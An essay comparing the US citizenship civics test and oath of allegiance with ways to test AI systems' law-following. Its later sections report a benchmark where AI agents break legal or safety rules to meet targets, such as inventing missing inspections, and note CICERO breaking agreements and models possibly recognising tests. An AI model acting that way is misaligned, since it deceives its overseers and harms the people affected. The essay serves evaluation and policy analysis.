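Most applicants for US citizenship pass the civics and English tests. USCIS's *Records Study for the Naturalization Test* found that 95.8 percent passed overall in fiscal year 2010, with 97.5 percent passing civics and 97.0 percent passing English. In 2003–04, before the agency redesigned the test, the overall rate was 87.1 percent, and English was the bigger obstacle. USCIS normally publishes only a combined rate, which CLINIC's *Preserving Access to Naturalization for the Most Vulnerable Applicants* (2021) gives as 91 percent in September 2020. These rates exclude people who never applied because they expected to fail. The Congressional Research Service's *Naturalization* (2025) cites an estimate that 9 million permanent residents met the age and residence conditions for citizenship in January 2023, but nobody knows how many of them hadn't applied because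 of the test.

It is too early to tell how much the 2025 change will matter. According to the Center for Immigration Studies' *USCIS Updates the Naturalization Civics Test*, the pass rate on the 2020 version was close to the rate on the 2008 one. USCIS says it used the 2020 version too briefly to assess its effects. The agency had tried out the questions beforehand on volunteers from citizenship classes, but it never published how many passed. The League's coalition cites informal reports that there were only about 250 volunteers.

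Citizens by birth do much worse. The Institute for Citizens & Scholars' *National Survey Finds Just 1 in 3 Americans Would Pass Citizenship Test* (2018) reported that 36 percent passed a multiple-choice version, which should be easier than answering aloud. Only 13 percent knew when the Constitution was ratified, and most of the rest chose 1776. A later survey, reported in Axios' *A majority in every state but Vermont would fail a test* (2019), found that a majority could pass in only one state. Results were better when Xavier University researchers asked 1,000 adults ten random questions from the real test. Nearly a third failed, The World (2016) reported.

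The surveys disagree too much to give a reliable figure for the public, perhaps because they used different questions. Unlike applicants, the respondents had no reason to study. Senator Hirono's letter uses the 2018 survey to argue that the old test was not too easy. The survey is better evidence that the test measures preparation and that the country functions even though many citizens would fail it.

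### What a pass shows about a person

Officials have disagreed for more than a century about what the test is for. Before 1906 judges made up their own questions. In 1902 the Mississippi Supreme Court found that a man with little knowledge of the Constitution could still become a citizen, since an ignorant laborer could behave as worthily as a great man. A federal court in Washington State disagreed six years later, holding that nobody could be attached to the Constitution without some understanding of it. In the 1930s the immigration commissioner, D.W. MacCormack, wanted examiners to look for that attachment instead of memorized facts, and to avoid trick questions. In 1950 Congress made knowledge of history and government a separate requirement.

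USCIS now defends the civics test on the practical ground that citizens who understand the government can take part in it. Some questions do help with this. For example, a voter who knows that Congress writes federal laws knows who is responsible for a bad one. But few voters need to know the date of the Constitution, and no citizen loses the right to vote for not knowing it.

The test is better evidence of effort than of residence or belief. The nurse has to find the list, study it after work and go over it until she can answer aloud in English, and most people would not do that for something they did not want. Passing is weak evidence that she has lived among Americans, because she could have learned the same answers from flash cards in Manila. At most, it shows that she has heard of the country's principles, not that she accepts them, since someone who despises free speech can recite the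 First Amendment correctly.

### The schooling objection

Critics argue that the test measures schooling more than commitment. The League's coalition says the new version will be hardest on older, poorer or less literate applicants. Hirono's letter adds that USCIS froze a grant program that had helped more than 375,000 permanent residents prepare for citizenship.

The case of the nurse's brother, who left school at sixteen, shows why this objection is strong. If his sister needs ten hours to learn the list and he needs sixty, he must study six times as long to reach the same pass mark. Anyone who treats the result as a measure of commitment should give his pass more weight than hers, and perhaps should do the same for a narrow failure, but the officer records only whether he passed.

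Defenders can reply that the questions and answers are free, applicants get a second attempt, and the age and disability exemptions protect many of those who would struggle most. Pass rates support this defense, at least for the old version. These are good reasons to think the test excludes few of those who take it, but they also weaken the claim that it measures anything important. USCIS could test the objection by publishing first-attempt results by age and education. In a 1986 law, Congress let immigrants gaining legal status take an approved course instead of the exam. A course shows effort more directly, and a person who reads slowly can finish it.

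### Why a perfect score means little for a language model

Language models passed harder civics exams several years ago. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 earned a 5, the top mark, on the Advanced Placement exams in U.S. government and U.S. history, which American high school students take for college credit. The 128 citizenship questions and their answers are on a public website and in study guides across the internet, so a current model should get nearly all of them right. It might miss questions about officeholders, such as the name of the Speaker of the House, if an election came after its training data ended.

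A test result is informative only if applicants who have the quality that officials want pass more often than applicants who lack it. In terms of odds:

odds of commitment after a pass = odds before × P(pass if committed) / P(pass if not committed)

Suppose that 95 percent of committed human applicants pass the test, but only 60 percent of uncommitted ones do, because some of them don't bother to study. If an officer starts with even odds, a pass raises the estimated chance that the applicant is committed only from 50 percent to about 61 percent. A model that would obey the law and a model that would ignore it both learned the answers from the same web pages, so each passes about 99.9 percent of the time, and a pass leaves the officer's estimate at 50 percent.

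The model also learned the civics answers without having to study, because its developer included the text in its training data. It learned English the same way, and current models write it better than many native speakers.

Examiners could learn more by writing new questions. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) tested 60 models on 1,171 questions from 30 professional exams. When the researchers reworded questions, even the best models' scores dropped, which suggests that their original scores depended partly on familiar wording. *CIVI* (2026) used 4,097 questions about several countries to test models that search for civic information. On a subset of 150 questions, people got 92.7 percent right and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.3 percent.

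These results matter to someone who wants an AI agent to explain how to register to vote, but they measure skill at finding and using information. A better search tool could close the gap without making the model more trustworthy. A harder civics test would have the same limitation.

### Law-following AI

An examiner should care more about whether an AI system obeys the law than whether it can describe it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to comply with the law and refuse illegal orders, including orders from the people the agents work for. The proposal concerns agents that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts, and so could also commit crimes with a computer.

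*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before governments give AI agents official power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when told not to. An official who wants to destroy evidence usually needs a clerk to do it, and the clerk may refuse because it is wrong or because she could go to prison. If an obedient AI agent does the clerk's job, the official needs nobody's cooperation.

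The proposal would place legal duties on AI agents without requiring legal personhood or giving them the rights of persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent in Spanish law, which recognizes some entities without legal personality. An unsettled estate, for example, can owe tax. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, goes further and argues that agents are becoming subjects of law in practice, whatever their legal status. His example is a start-up whose agent scrapes websites for market research, perhaps in breach of the sites' terms.

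A nurse applying for naturalization has been subject to American law since she arrived, so her record shows whether she obeyed it. An AI system has no comparable record, but it could build one if it were given legal duties before anyone decided whether to give it rights.

Deciding which laws should count is harder. An agent working in twenty countries would face laws that contradict each other, and some that most people think unjust. The average citizen often breaks minor rules, so requiring perfect obedience would be stricter than the standard naturalization applies to people. An agent could obey every statute and still do harm through a loophole. Kolt also expects agents to help write and interpret the law, which would give them influence over their own test. A sensible test would begin with conduct that is criminal nearly everywhere, such as fraud, theft and breaking into computers. Law-following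 AI has academic support beyond its first proponents. Thirty-two researchers, including Salib, contributed to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues' *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which describes law-following AI only as "plausibly desirable."

### Testing an agent that gains by breaking the rules

In December 2025 Miles Li, Benjamin Fung and colleagues published *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, which comes close to what such an examiner would need. It has 40 scenarios in which an agent must carry out a multi-step task and meet a performance target that conflicts with a legal, ethical or safety rule. In one version of each scenario, the instructions order the agent to get the result. In the other, the agent isn't told to do anything wrong but can meet the target only by breaking the rule. For instance, an agent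 filing safety reports might be able to reach 100 percent on time only by inventing the missing inspections.

Across twelve leading models, the violation rate ranged from 1.3 percent to 71.4 percent, and nine of the twelve fell between 30 and 50 percent. More capable models were not reliably safer, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest rate. Models also often judged their own agents' actions to be unethical when asked about them separately. A civics test for AI systems would therefore be nearly worthless, because a model can recognize that an action is unethical and still take it.

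A test like this separates good candidates from bad ones much better than the civics test does. Suppose one model breaks the rules in 2 percent of scenarios and another in 40 percent, which is typical of the benchmark. The first would get through ten varied scenarios without a violation about 82 percent of the time (0.98¹⁰), and the second about 0.6 percent of the time (0.6¹⁰). The first model is therefore about 135 times more likely to finish without a violation, whereas both are equally likely to pass the citizenship questions.

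That figure assumes that neither model recognizes the scenarios as tests. The benchmark covers ethical and safety rules as well as laws, and its scores are for models from 2025, most of which developers have since replaced. An official version would need scenarios written by lawyers who could identify the law the agent would be breaking. It would also need lawful tasks that look suspicious, such as a manager's legitimate request to delete old customer records, because otherwise a useless agent could pass by refusing everything.

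## The oath of allegiance and the security of citizenship

Even after she passes every test, the nurse is only a permanent resident with an approved application until she takes the oath of allegiance. She can still lose that approval. The eCFR's *Oath of Allegiance* requires her to complete another questionnaire immediately before the ceremony. If her answers reveal something unfavorable, such as a new arrest, officials take her name off the list. They also presume that an applicant who misses more than one ceremony without good cause has given up on becoming a citizen.

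The oath combines a promise about the applicant's future conduct, a public ceremony that makes her a citizen, and a sworn statement that she can lose her citizenship for if it was false. An AI system might be able to do some of these but not others.

### What the applicant swears

An applicant for U.S. citizenship begins the oath by renouncing "all allegiance and fidelity" to any foreign state of which she has been a citizen. The United States does not make her hand in her old passport, and whether she keeps her first nationality depends on the other country's law. If she is from the Philippines, she loses her Philippine citizenship when she becomes an American, but a 2003 Philippine law lets her recover it by swearing allegiance to the Philippines. The State Department does not normally treat that second oath as a sign that she wants to give up her U.S. citizenship. It is doubtful that an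 applicant who already plans to take the Philippine oath can truthfully swear the American one "without any mental reservation," but officials seem to tolerate this.

She then promises to support and defend the Constitution and laws "against all enemies, foreign and domestic," and to bear them true faith and allegiance. These promises are so general that it is hard to say what, short of treason, would break them. Her American-born colleagues have to obey the same laws without having made these promises.

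The military promises are more concrete. She agrees to bear arms, to do noncombatant service in the armed forces, and to do civilian work of national importance, each "when required by the law." The country has drafted nobody since 1973 and has never drafted women, so she will probably never have to keep these promises. Refusing to promise military service has still kept people from becoming citizens. In 1929 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal of citizenship to Rosika Schwimmer, a middle-aged Hungarian pacifist who would not agree to take up arms, although no law would have required her to. The Court abandoned that position in 1946. Congress wrote the military promises into the statute in 1950, along with exemptions for religious objectors.

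Finally, she swears that she takes the obligation freely. Anyone who has held a foreign title of nobility must also renounce it in public.

### Exemptions for conscience and disability

An applicant who cannot swear for reasons of religion or "good conscience" can solemnly affirm instead and leave out "so help me God." The statute's text, in the govinfo edition, sets a narrower exemption from the military promises. It covers only objections based on "religious training and belief" involving a relation to a Supreme Being, and excludes "a merely personal moral code." But in Vietnam-era draft cases, the Supreme Court read similar words to include deeply held moral beliefs, and USCIS has since accepted objectors who are not religious. An objector can omit the promise to bear arms, or both military promises, but must still promise the civilian work.

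Some applicants cannot understand the oath. The disability exemption from the English and civics tests did not cover it, and this kept some of the most severely disabled people from naturalizing (ILRC 2024). In 2000, *Public Law 106–448* let officials waive the oath for someone who cannot understand it, or cannot communicate that she does, because of a disability or mental impairment. The law treats such a person as attached to the Constitution without further proof.

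Congress lets some people become citizens without taking the oath of allegiance. It created this waiver for people who were already legal persons living in the country and were kept from citizenship by a formality, which makes it a weak precedent for giving AI systems legal standing. If an AI system could not understand its obligations, that would be a good reason to refuse it powers that depend on keeping them.

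### Attachment to the Constitution

The oath concerns the future, but the applicant must also show that she is already "attached to the principles of the Constitution." Under the eCFR, she must have been attached to them throughout the statutory period. The Code of Federal Regulations (2009) describes attachment as a mental attitude, with a "depth of conviction" that would lead her to actively support the Constitution. A federal judge who approved an application in 1972 observed in *Opinion Granting Petition for Naturalization* that nobody had ever defined the term precisely.

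Officers have little evidence of an applicant's attachment to the Constitution beyond her answers and the organizations she has joined. USCIS gave "full attachment" as one reason for reviving neighborhood investigations, but few people discuss their views on the Constitution with their neighbors.

Applicants in Germany sign a commitment to the constitutional order, which since 2024 has also covered the country's special historical responsibility for Nazi injustice, especially the protection of Jewish life. Before they receive their certificates, they also solemnly declare that they will respect the constitution and the laws and do nothing to harm the country. They do not promise to fight, and since 2024 they have not had to give up their previous nationality. Officials can cancel citizenship obtained by lying, but only within ten years, while American law has no such time limit.

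### Whether oaths change behavior

Researchers have tested whether promising to be honest makes people more honest. The largest experiment, published in the peer-reviewed paper *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025), had 21,506 participants in Britain and the United States. They earned money in a sorting task and then reported their own earnings. The researchers took 35 percent of the reported amount as a tax, which went to the Red Cross, so anyone who reported less kept more. Some participants took one of 21 versions of an honesty oath, and a control group took none.

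In the fuller prepublication version of *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), people who took an oath reported 86.2 percent of their income on average, compared with 82.3 percent for those who took none. Ten of the 21 oaths produced a clear improvement of 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The most effective oath, a declaration that participants would give honest information when reporting their final income from the sorting task, reduced the share who underreported from 31.3 percent to 18.5 percent. Neither swearing "upon my honor" nor declaring oneself an honest person had a credible effect.

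These results are discouraging for the oath of allegiance, which is solemn and general like the oaths that failed. Timing may also matter, since participants reported 87.4 percent of their income when they took the oath just before reporting it and 85.0 percent when they took it earlier in the session. A new citizen might not face a real test of her allegiance for decades, and the researchers do not know how long an oath's effect lasts.

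It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from promising. No group read the same words without committing to them, so the best oath may have worked mainly by reminding people of the rule. This would fit the strong result for an oath in which participants acknowledged that misreporting was forbidden.

An earlier series of seven experiments, reported in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023), tested oaths alongside loyalty to another person among 7,566 people in Britain, the United States and Mexico. An oath alone cut the odds of dishonest reporting by about a fifth. When participants also had a commitment to a partner, for instance because the two split the reward, the reduction was only about 5 percent and could have been due to chance. Commitment to a partner alone did not reliably make people more dishonest. The experiments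 were anonymous games with small stakes, but they suggest that a promise to follow a rule is weaker when somebody close to you benefits from breaking it.

The experiments support the questionnaire before the ceremony more than the oath itself, because the questionnaire covers specific facts and the applicant answers it at the moment a lie would help her.

### Citizenship after the oath

The nurse's probation ends when she takes the oath. No officer will review her character again, and the government cannot deport her for a crime that would have made her lose her green card. Three Supreme Court decisions show how secure her citizenship is.

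William Schneiderman came from Russia as a small child, joined a communist youth group as a teenager, and became a citizen in 1927. In 1939 the government sued to cancel his citizenship, claiming that he had not been attached to the Constitution during the five years before his naturalization. The Supreme Court ruled for him in *Schneiderman v. United States* (1943), applying the strict standard of proof that the government must still meet to strip someone of citizenship. It held that his membership did not prove he personally accepted every revolutionary statement in the party's literature. It also reasoned that someone could want radical changes to the Constitution and still be attached to its principles, since the Constitution provides for its own amendment. Courts had previously cancelled citizenship much more readily. In 1928 the Supreme Court upheld the cancellation of a woman's citizenship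 because she had filed her certificate of arrival after her application instead of with it.

*Schneider v. Rusk* (1964) concerned a German-born woman who had come to the United States as a child, become a citizen at sixteen, and later settled in Germany with her German husband. Under a 1952 law, naturalized citizens lost their citizenship if they lived for three years in the country where they were born, while Americans by birth could live abroad indefinitely. The Court struck the law down, holding that Congress could not assume that naturalized citizens as a group were less loyal.

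Beys Afroyim, a Polish-born painter and naturalized American, voted in an Israeli election in 1951, and the State Department told him he had forfeited his citizenship under federal law. In *Afroyim v. Rusk* (1967), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Congress cannot take citizenship from anyone who has not voluntarily given it up.

The government can generally cancel a naturalized citizen's citizenship only if something was wrong when the person obtained it. A court can revoke it if the person did not meet a legal requirement at the time, or deliberately hid or misrepresented a material fact. If the person lied, any children who became citizens through them can lose their citizenship too. People who naturalized through military service can also lose their citizenship if the military discharges them under other than honorable conditions before they have served honorably for five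 years.

### Using later conduct as evidence

An oath is hard to prove false because the government must show what someone believed on a particular day in the past. Congress made this easier in cases where a new citizen, within five years of naturalizing, joins an organization whose members cannot naturalize, such as a communist party. A court may treat her membership as evidence that she was not attached to the Constitution when she took the oath.

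Some people would use later conduct more widely. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Witness Written Question/Follow-up*, a witness answering Senator Peter Welch agreed with the Court in *Schneider* that the rights of naturalized and native-born citizens are "of the same dignity." But he argued that conduct after naturalization should count when it reliably shows that the oath was untruthful. He opposed using it to punish beliefs that a citizen adopted later, and wrote that every citizen has the right to a real change of heart.

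This distinction is sound in principle but hard to apply. Suppose a man praises a terrorist group eight years after his oath. He may have admired it all along or changed his mind last year, and his words would be the same either way. The strict standard of proof in *Schneiderman* protects people who changed their minds. Without it, officials could treat almost any later opinion as proof of an earlier lie.

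The government is now trying to denaturalize more people, although the standard of proof is the same. It filed about 11 denaturalization cases a year between 1990 and 2017. In June 2025 the Justice Department told its civil lawyers to pursue denaturalization wherever the law and the evidence allowed, and in December the *New York Times* reported that USCIS wanted its field offices to refer 100 to 200 possible cases a month. Many of these would probably fail in court, but a citizen has to defend herself even against a weak case, and she has no right to a government-funded lawyer in a civil suit.

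### Sincerity in a system trained to say the words

An applicant must intend "in good faith" to carry out the oath. A developer could get almost any current language model to recite it with a single instruction. That does not by itself make the words insincere, since the nurse also learned them from someone else, and American children recite the Pledge of Allegiance for years before they understand it. But, as with the civics answers, a model would recite the oath whether or not it was disposed to keep it.

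Examiners could adapt the tax experiment to test whether the promise changed anything. They could have half of several thousand instances of a model promise to be honest, then give every instance a private chance to underreport income. They could also add a group that the human experiment lacked, which would read the same words without promising. If all the groups cheated equally often, the oath would be worthless. If the instances that promised cheated least, the oath would work at least as a promise does for people, provided the model did not recognize the test.

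The oath's effect would last only while the promise was in an instance's context, because a new instance would not remember swearing it. The developer could include the oath in every instance's instructions, or train the model to behave as if it had sworn. Either might work well, but the ceremony would add nothing to the effect of the instructions or training.

A promise can also be sincere when it is made and still not be binding in practice. In 2022 Meta introduced CICERO, a program that combined a language model with a planning system to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. Meta designed it to send messages that matched its current plans. But it recalculated those plans every turn, and having made a promise did not count as a reason to keep it once a better move appeared. Critics who examined its games found that it broke agreements with other players. Betrayal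 is normal in Diplomacy, and the system is old, so this is weak evidence of how often current models keep their word. It does show why examiners should check what a system does when keeping a promise puts it at a disadvantage.

Alexander and Simon, who count promise-keeping among their criteria for personhood, suggest that the more an AI system saw itself as the kind of being that keeps its commitments, the more reliably it might keep them. The human experiments offer little support for this, since people who declared themselves honest were not reliably more honest. But declaring oneself honest in a single sentence on a website is very different from holding a lasting view of oneself, so the suggestion remains untested.

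### Loyalty to a developer

The oath's renunciation clause is meant for people with ties to a foreign government, but an AI system's strongest tie is usually to the company that made it. A nurse whose hospital told her to falsify records could refuse and look for another job, but if an AI model refused, its developer could retrain it until it agreed.

The developer's power also casts doubt on whether a model could take the oath "freely," as it would have to promise. A model trained by its developer to accept the oath never had a real opportunity to decline. An immigrant whose employer could rewrite her memories would not be taking the oath freely either, however willing she seemed.

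In the partner experiments, people's oaths had less effect when they were also committed to someone who gained from dishonesty. An AI system would often be in that position, because its developer would gain from many of the things it might do wrong. Nobody knows whether models respond to divided loyalty as people do, but examiners could test this by presenting the same temptation twice, once with the developer as the beneficiary and once with a stranger.

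It would make more sense for the developer, rather than the AI system, to make the oath's renunciation. A company could sign an enforceable undertaking not to train or instruct the system to break the law on its behalf, and a court could fine it for a breach. The developer should also swear to the facts about the system, because a model can be wrong about its own dispositions without lying, whereas the developer has the test results and knows which ones it left out of the application.

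The promise to bear arms would have practical consequences for an AI system, which might be very useful in a war. A government could be tempted to grant legal standing in return for military service, and a single oath might commit a million instances to serve. A legislature would do better to leave this promise out of the oath and decide separately which systems, if any, may use weapons.

### What an AI system could lose

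If a court cancels the nurse's citizenship, she loses her vote and her passport and normally becomes a permanent resident again. The government may then try to deport her. She could also go to prison for lying under oath. These threats give her a reason to tell the truth even if the oath itself does not affect her.

Penalties give an AI system a reason to keep its oath only if it cares about what it would lose. Even a system that wanted to go on existing might not fear the most likely penalty, the reversible suspension that Alexander and Simon defend. They point out that a detained human experiences the detention and loses that part of her life, while a suspended system need not. This makes suspension easier to justify but also a weak deterrent. Deletion would be a stronger threat, but in their view a recognized AI person would have a fundamental right against it.

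Losing property would probably matter more to a system that had plans for it. For copies, a legislature could borrow the American rule about children. If a model obtained its status through a false statement, any copy that got its status from the original should lose it too. This would be fairer to a copy than to a child, who did nothing wrong, because the copy has the same dispositions as the original.

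### One judgment and a changing model

Officials judge an applicant's allegiance once and do not reassess it, partly because they assume that an adult's character is fairly stable. Most people change slowly and for their own reasons, though a loyal citizen may become a traitor at sixty.

Suppose a model passes every test on Monday, truthfully swears to obey the law, and receives a status as secure as citizenship. On Tuesday its developer retrains it to steal from customers' accounts. The rules that protect the nurse would then protect the model too. The government could not cancel the model's status for fraud, because Monday's oath was true, and *Afroyim* would bar cancelling it for Tuesday's conduct.

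*Afroyim* could also fail to protect a system that deserved protection, because the decision allows people to give up their citizenship voluntarily. A developer that wanted its property back could retrain the model to ask to give up its status, and the request would look voluntary.

Alexander and Simon's proposed right to keep a single, unified identity would help with this by limiting what a developer could change. Otherwise, a state could suspend the status after any significant retraining until examiners had checked the new version. The regulations already address a small version of this problem with the questionnaire before the ceremony, which checks what has changed since the interview.

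Critics might object that this would create the kind of second-class membership that the Supreme Court rejected in *Schneider*. But the law in that case was based on suspicion of naturalized citizens as a group, while the condition on a model's status would be based on an identifiable company's actual power to rewrite the model. The objection would be much stronger if the company gave up that power and nobody else had it.

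In one respect, an AI system's oath would be easier to check than a person's. Nobody can go back and question a person as she was on the day she became a citizen, but a state could keep a sealed copy of the model that took the oath, along with the software and instructions it ran with. If the model later did something terrible, examiners could put the copy in the same situation and see whether it did the same. They could also use tests invented after the oath. If the copy behaved badly, the original approval was a mistake. If it behaved well, examiners would next look at what the developer had changed since the oath.
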